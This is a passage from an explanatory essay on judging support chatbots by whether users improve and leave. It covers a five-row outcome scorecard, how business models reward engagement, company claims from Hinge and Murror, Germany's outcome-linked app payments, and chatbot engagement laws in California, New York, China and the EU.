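The survey can also intrude in small ways. An email with the chatbot's name in the subject line could reveal to a user's partner that the user had sought help. To reduce intrusion, the survey team could let people choose how it contacts them, ask no more than five or six questions, share only totals with the company, and delete the contact details after the last follow-up.

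### A scorecard

The results fit into five rows:

| Measure | January starters (invented) | Who collects it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement among everyone who started | 44%, against 36% without the chatbot | Outside survey team | At day 90, for each quarter's starters; a new waiting group once a year and after any major change to the model |
| Durable graduation | 28% | Company logs returns; survey team asks why people came back and contacts some who didn't | Six months after exit, for each quarter's starters |
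| Harmful exits | 17.5% | Outside survey team, with a clinician on call | At day 90, with a short check two weeks after exit for a random sample |
| Endorsed continued use | 18% | Outside survey team | At day 90, again a month later, then twice a year |
| Serious-harm guardrails | Every case | Clinicians who don't report to the product team | Continuously, with a weekly review |

Every percentage is out of the 1,000 people who started. An exit counts as harmful if the person left and got worse (35 people), or left without improving and has no other help (140 people). The label doesn't mean that the chatbot caused the harm, which only a comparison with the waiting group could show. The survey team needs a clinician because it will sometimes reach one of these people while they are in trouble.

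Endorsed continued use covers the 180 of the 300 stayers who said in both surveys that they wanted to keep using the chatbot about as much as they do now. The same surveys should ask how much time people spend with others. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study in which autistic children had a social robot at home and then went without it, recommends measuring both engagement and whether a device is displacing human contact. It also advises treating lower anxiety and a better social life as separate outcomes, because one can happen without the other.

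Serious harms, such as suicide attempts and psychotic episodes, need their own row because surveys are bad at finding them. If none of the 120 people who answered reports one, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 17 of the 700 leavers. People who have died can't answer. The clinicians would have to collect reports from users, families and staff and, where the law and users' consent allow it, check death records, as a study of drug treatment in England did.

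Before each test, the company should decide what would stop a launch. For most rows, that could be a fall larger than the margin of error. For serious harm, a few credible cases linked to a new version should be enough to pause it while the clinicians investigate, even if improvement has gone up. The company shouldn't combine the rows into one score, because 20 extra graduations could then offset a suicide attempt.

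## Who would adopt such a measure: business models and law

The scorecard would show a company how many of its users got better and left. Whether the company would welcome this information depends mostly on how it makes money and partly on what the law requires it to record.

### What a departure costs

Here is how Ruth's and Owen's departures affect the company under six ways of earning money:

| Source of revenue | Ruth leaves because she is better | Owen leaves because it didn't help |
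|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Loses the ads she would have seen | Loses the ads he would have seen |
| Monthly subscription | Loses her later payments | Loses his later payments |
| Payment per use | Loses her later use, and has already earned less if it helped her in fewer messages | Loses his later use |
| One-time fee | Loses nothing and saves the cost of serving her | The same, unless he gets a refund |
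| Employer or insurer contract | Loses nothing if the price is per person covered, but loses her fee if it is per active user | The same, though many users like Owen could cost the company the contract |
| Payment for results | Earns the payment | Earns nothing |

The company directly earns more from Ruth than from Owen only if it is paid for results. A one-time fee removes its reason to keep people using the product, but also much of its reason to help them once they have paid. A contract with an employer can bring back the reason to keep people using the chatbot if the employer bases renewal on how many of its staff use it.

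A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every reply, so its most profitable customers may be those who have stopped using the chatbot but forgotten to cancel.

For a subscription, a short calculation shows what faster help costs. Let *p* be the monthly price, *F* the months a user pays for at first, and *B* the months they pay for later, when they return with new problems. Let *r* be the number of new paying users each user brings in, which has to be below 1 for the formula to work. Dividing by 1 − *r* allows for the new users bringing in others:

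revenue per user = *p* × (*F* + *B*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

With an invented price of $15 a month:

| Version of the chatbot | *F* | *B* | *r* | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in six months | 6 | 0 | 0 | $90 |
| Solves it in two months | 2 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Two months, and half the users return once for two months | 2 | 1 | 0 | $45 |
| The same, and every two users bring in one more | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | $90 |

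Helping people four months sooner costs the company $60 per user. It recovers that money only if half of them return with a new problem and every two of them recruit another customer. If the slower version also earns some referrals, the faster one needs more referrals to match its revenue. If the company spends $40 per user on advertising, the faster version loses $10 on each user who neither returns nor recommends it.

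A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has less to lose when users stop needing support, because Ruth might keep paying for help with spreadsheets. OpenAI's argument that users stay subscribed when the product helps them is therefore more plausible for ChatGPT than for a support app, although OpenAI still set itself a target for daily users in October 2025.

### Companies that say they welcome departures

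The dating app Hinge has advertised itself since 2019 as "designed to be deleted". Through its "We Met" feature, Hinge asks users who have exchanged phone numbers whether they went on a date and whether they would want to see that kind of person again. It uses the answers to improve its recommendations.

A good date is closer to an outcome than a count of messages is, but it is still only a proxy for what the slogan promises. Someone who had a pleasant first date every week for two years would score very well without ever deleting the app. Hinge's owner, Match Group, reports its number of paying users and its revenue per paying user to investors, and a couple who delete the app together reduce the number of paying users by up to two.

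In February 2024, users sued Match in a federal court in California, alleging that Hinge, Tinder and The League use addictive, game-like features to keep people paying, contrary to Hinge's slogan. Match called the suit ridiculous and said that its business doesn't depend on advertising or engagement measures. The point about advertising is fair, since Match earns most of its money from subscriptions and extras, but subscriptions also reward a company for slow results, as the calculation shows. In 2025, Match paid $14 million to settle a separate case in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of, among other things, making subscriptions hard to cancel.

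Murror, a small app for self-reflection, has gone further, according to Truong, one of its makers. In *The hardest design problem in AI*, Truong writes that Murror began with streaks, daily prompts and notifications after 24 hours of inactivity. The team then noticed that the users who were growing the most left longer gaps between visits, while many of the most engaged kept returning to the same issues without changing anything. It removed the streaks and added "graduation moments", in which the app tells people who have made progress that they can step away. It also changed its main measure from daily users to "life moments influenced", the occasions when someone applied what they had learned in a real conversation or decision. Truong reports that daily users dipped at first while monthly users and referrals rose.

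If so, Murror is an example of referrals making up for shorter use. But the post gives no figures, no comparison group and no way of counting a life moment. When a reader asked how the company reliably measures something that happens outside the app, nobody answered.

A second post, Truong's *Our "inactive" users taught us what success actually looks like*, describes asking people who had gone quiet why they stopped. One had needed the app less since a difficult conversation with her partner went well. Truong doesn't say how many people the company contacted or how many replied, so these could be three successes on a list made up mostly of people the app didn't help. Murror also tracks "quiet confidence", its name for users who cut back while their referrals and satisfaction go up. The company reports that these users recommend the app more than daily users do, but rising referrals are part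 of how it defines the group. Another reader asked how to tell a graduated user from a frustrated one early on. Truong thanked the reader but didn't address the question.

Another developer had the same experience but drew the opposite conclusion. *Why I Pivoted from an AI Counseling Service* (2025) describes how the developer replaced a counseling chatbot with an AI girlfriend because too few people came back. Counseling users often left "once they feel their issue is resolved". The AI girlfriend had higher early retention, and the developer had noticed that people stayed longest once they saw the chatbot as someone to talk to rather than a tool. The developer says the product avoids language that encourages dependency.

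Like Murror's claims, these are unaudited, and the counseling product may not have been very good. But if the developer is right about why people left, the product did poorly commercially because it worked.

### Paying for results in Germany

Germany has the most developed system for paying for health apps based on what they achieve. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists there have been able to prescribe apps from a list kept by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, and public health insurers have had to pay for them.

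To get a permanent place on the list, a manufacturer has to show that its app has a positive effect on care, using a study that compares patients with and without the app. The effect can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms of depression, or an improvement in how patients manage their treatment, such as better health literacy. An app with promising early data can go on the list for a trial period, usually a year, while the manufacturer collects the evidence. The manufacturer sets the price at first and later has to negotiate it with the insurers' national association.

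The study addresses what would have happened to patients without the app. But once an app was on the list, insurers used to pay the same price for each prescription whether or not that patient improved. A law passed in 2024 requires that, starting in 2026, at least 20% of the negotiated price depend on results. For a hypothetical app that costs €220 per 90-day prescription, at least €44 would depend on results.

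The results that the lawmakers wanted manufacturers to track were patients' own reports of their health and satisfaction, and how long and how often they used the app. If the payment depends on usage, a patient like Ruth who recovers in three weeks and stops could reduce it, and insurers would in effect be paying for engagement. A safer contract would tie the €44 to health alone and count everyone who received a prescription, for the reasons that England's drug services and American job-training agencies discovered.

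The fixed 90-day price already has one advantage over a monthly subscription. If the patient gets better in the third week, the manufacturer loses only the chance of a second prescription.

### What the law requires

Laws can regulate a feature, such as a break reminder. They can also regulate a design goal, such as making people dependent, or make a company disclose a measurement. As of December 2026, the main rules on chatbots and engagement do these things in different mixtures:

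| Law or inquiry | Whom it covers | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Features, and disclosure of crisis referrals |
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Children | Features, and disclosure through risk assessments and audits |
| New York, 2025 law | Everyone | Features |
| New York, 2026 law | Under-18s | Features, including one limited rule on engagement |
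| China, 2026 measures | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | Features, design goals, and disclosure to regulators |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Users of online platforms and search engines | Risks created by design, and disclosure |
| FTC inquiry (2025) | Seven companies | Disclosure to the agency |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, though there is little evidence that such reminders help. From July 2027, companies must also report every year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. The law allows nothing else in the report. The number of referrals is as ambiguous as the number of departures, because it rises both when more users are in danger and when the chatbot gets better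 at detecting them.

SB 1119, which became law on September 10, 2026, according to CalMatters (2026), comes closer to a scorecard. Companies must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's summary, *SB 1119* (2026). Companies must publish their risk assessments, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

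New York's first law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a plan for responding to suicidal users. It also requires telling users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human, according to New York State's *New York § 1702* (2026).

A second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s and covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Companies can offer these features to adults only after checking their age. The banned features include flattery and responses that optimize engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company can therefore still optimize for engagement if doing so doesn't override the guardrails. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

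Two other bans in this law would affect anyone trying to measure outcomes. The chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted questions about their emotions, or use personal information from an earlier session. For example, a support chatbot couldn't greet a 16-year-old on Tuesday by asking how Monday's talk with a teacher went. An outside survey team probably still could, because the law concerns what the chatbot does, and this is another reason to have someone else ask the questions.

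China has the most direct rule on design goals. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of measures in force since July 15, covers services that offer continuing emotional interaction with a humanlike AI. Article 10 forbids companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 19 requires the chatbot to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep them from leaving. This would seem to outlaw the "one more thing" teaser that worked so well on American adults.

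A goal is hard for a regulator to observe. Companies must file a safety assessment when they launch a service and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages, and how long they use the service. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that it doesn't score dependence separately, so regulators may have to infer dependence from hours of use. The maximum fine is also small for a large company, at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), though regulators can also order a service to stop.

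The rules still changed what companies did, though their clearest effect so far has been to remove a product. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down their customized characters around the deadline, with about ten days' notice. Some users lost a companion they had modeled on a dead relative. A law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) expects the measures to move companies away from maximizing engagement.

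The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including to mental well-being. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this rule through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, which a marketing team might have presented as evidence of success.

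The act fits chatbots awkwardly because it was written for services that spread content to the public, and a conversation with a support chatbot is private. The Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act, and in its 2025 consultation on that law it asked about addictive design in consumer products generally.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and profit from engagement. In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the FTC asked each company about any connection it has made between revenue and numerical measures of use, and about every feature likely to make chats longer or more frequent. It also asked for monthly figures on daily and monthly users, and for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of session length and time spent. The monthly figures requested include new subscribers,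 but not how many people left or why.

The answers go to the FTC, which says it will report confidential information only in aggregate or anonymously. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

SB 243, New York's 2026 law and China's measures don't require anyone to find out how users are doing after they leave, and the legal risks may even discourage it. The FTC's order demands companies' assessments of negative effects, the remedies they considered and their reasons for rejecting them. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A company that knew 17.5% of its starters had left in a bad state could expect a plaintiff's lawyer to ask for that figure, while one that had never counted would have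 no figure to hand over. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every large company to do the count, so that the legal risk doesn't fall only on those that do it voluntarily.

### Making a claim checkable

Suppose a company announces that 28% of the people who start using its support chatbot durably graduate. It could make this claim easier to check by publishing its definitions, letting independent researchers use its data, or paying for an audit.

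Publishing definitions is the easiest step. Before it has results, the company should state who is in the denominator, when a user counts as having left, how long it waited for returns, and what share of people answered its survey. Even a simple count means little without a definition. The maker of ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reports an average of 50 interactions a day per user, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. A reader can't tell whether that figure includes misunderstandings, as the count in the voice-assistant trial did.

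A company can publish an excellent definition and then not follow it. An auditor could check by drawing 100 departures at random from the raw logs, recalculating their exit dates, and confirming that the survey team tried to reach the people in its sample. The auditor would also need the list of everyone who started, because omitting failures is the easiest way to raise a success rate. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for a regulator or an insurer to choose.

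An audit can confirm that the 28% follows from the company's definition, but not that the definition is sound. Outside researchers with access to the data could test the definition, and might find, for example, that many people relapse in the eighth month, just after a six-month check has ended. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public, and requires those platforms to pay for a yearly audit. No comparably broad rules exist for support chatbots.

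The first objection is cost. The invented trial in the worked example needed about 600 answers from each group to detect an 8-point benefit. At $25 per answer, all 1,200 would cost $30,000. The number of answers needed doesn't grow with the number of users, so a company with a million new users a year would pay 3 cents per new user. A company with 2,000 would pay $15 per new user, half of what it earns from someone it helps in two months. A legal duty should therefore apply only above a certain size, as China's does for existing services, and small companies could pool their surveys or publish only their definitions.

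Privacy is a stronger objection to open data than to audits. People tell support chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names from a transcript often won't hide who wrote it. China's measures forbid companies from giving records of users' interactions to third parties without consent, unless another law provides for it. Researchers could check a graduation rate without transcripts, using a random number for each user, the dates of first and last use, and the survey answers. They could analyze this data on the company's computers without taking a copy. Studying which replies helped people would require the conversations, and should be done only with each user's separate consent.

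Companies will also say that their figures are trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection for unreleased features and training details, but it is much harder to see how a rival could exploit knowing that a company waits six months before calling someone a graduate. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act can ask to change a researcher's request if it would expose trade secrets, and can remove confidential material from the audit reports they publish. California's choice to keep whole audit reports confidential protects companies more than that, but leaves parents with no reports to compare.

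Financial auditing offers a workable compromise between privacy and disclosure. Auditors see a company's private books, and the public sees the totals and the auditors' opinion of them. A company with a support chatbot could similarly publish its definition of the measure, the number of people who started, the share who answered, the result with its margin of error, and a signed statement from the auditor. Murror could publish its definition now by explaining how it counts a life moment.
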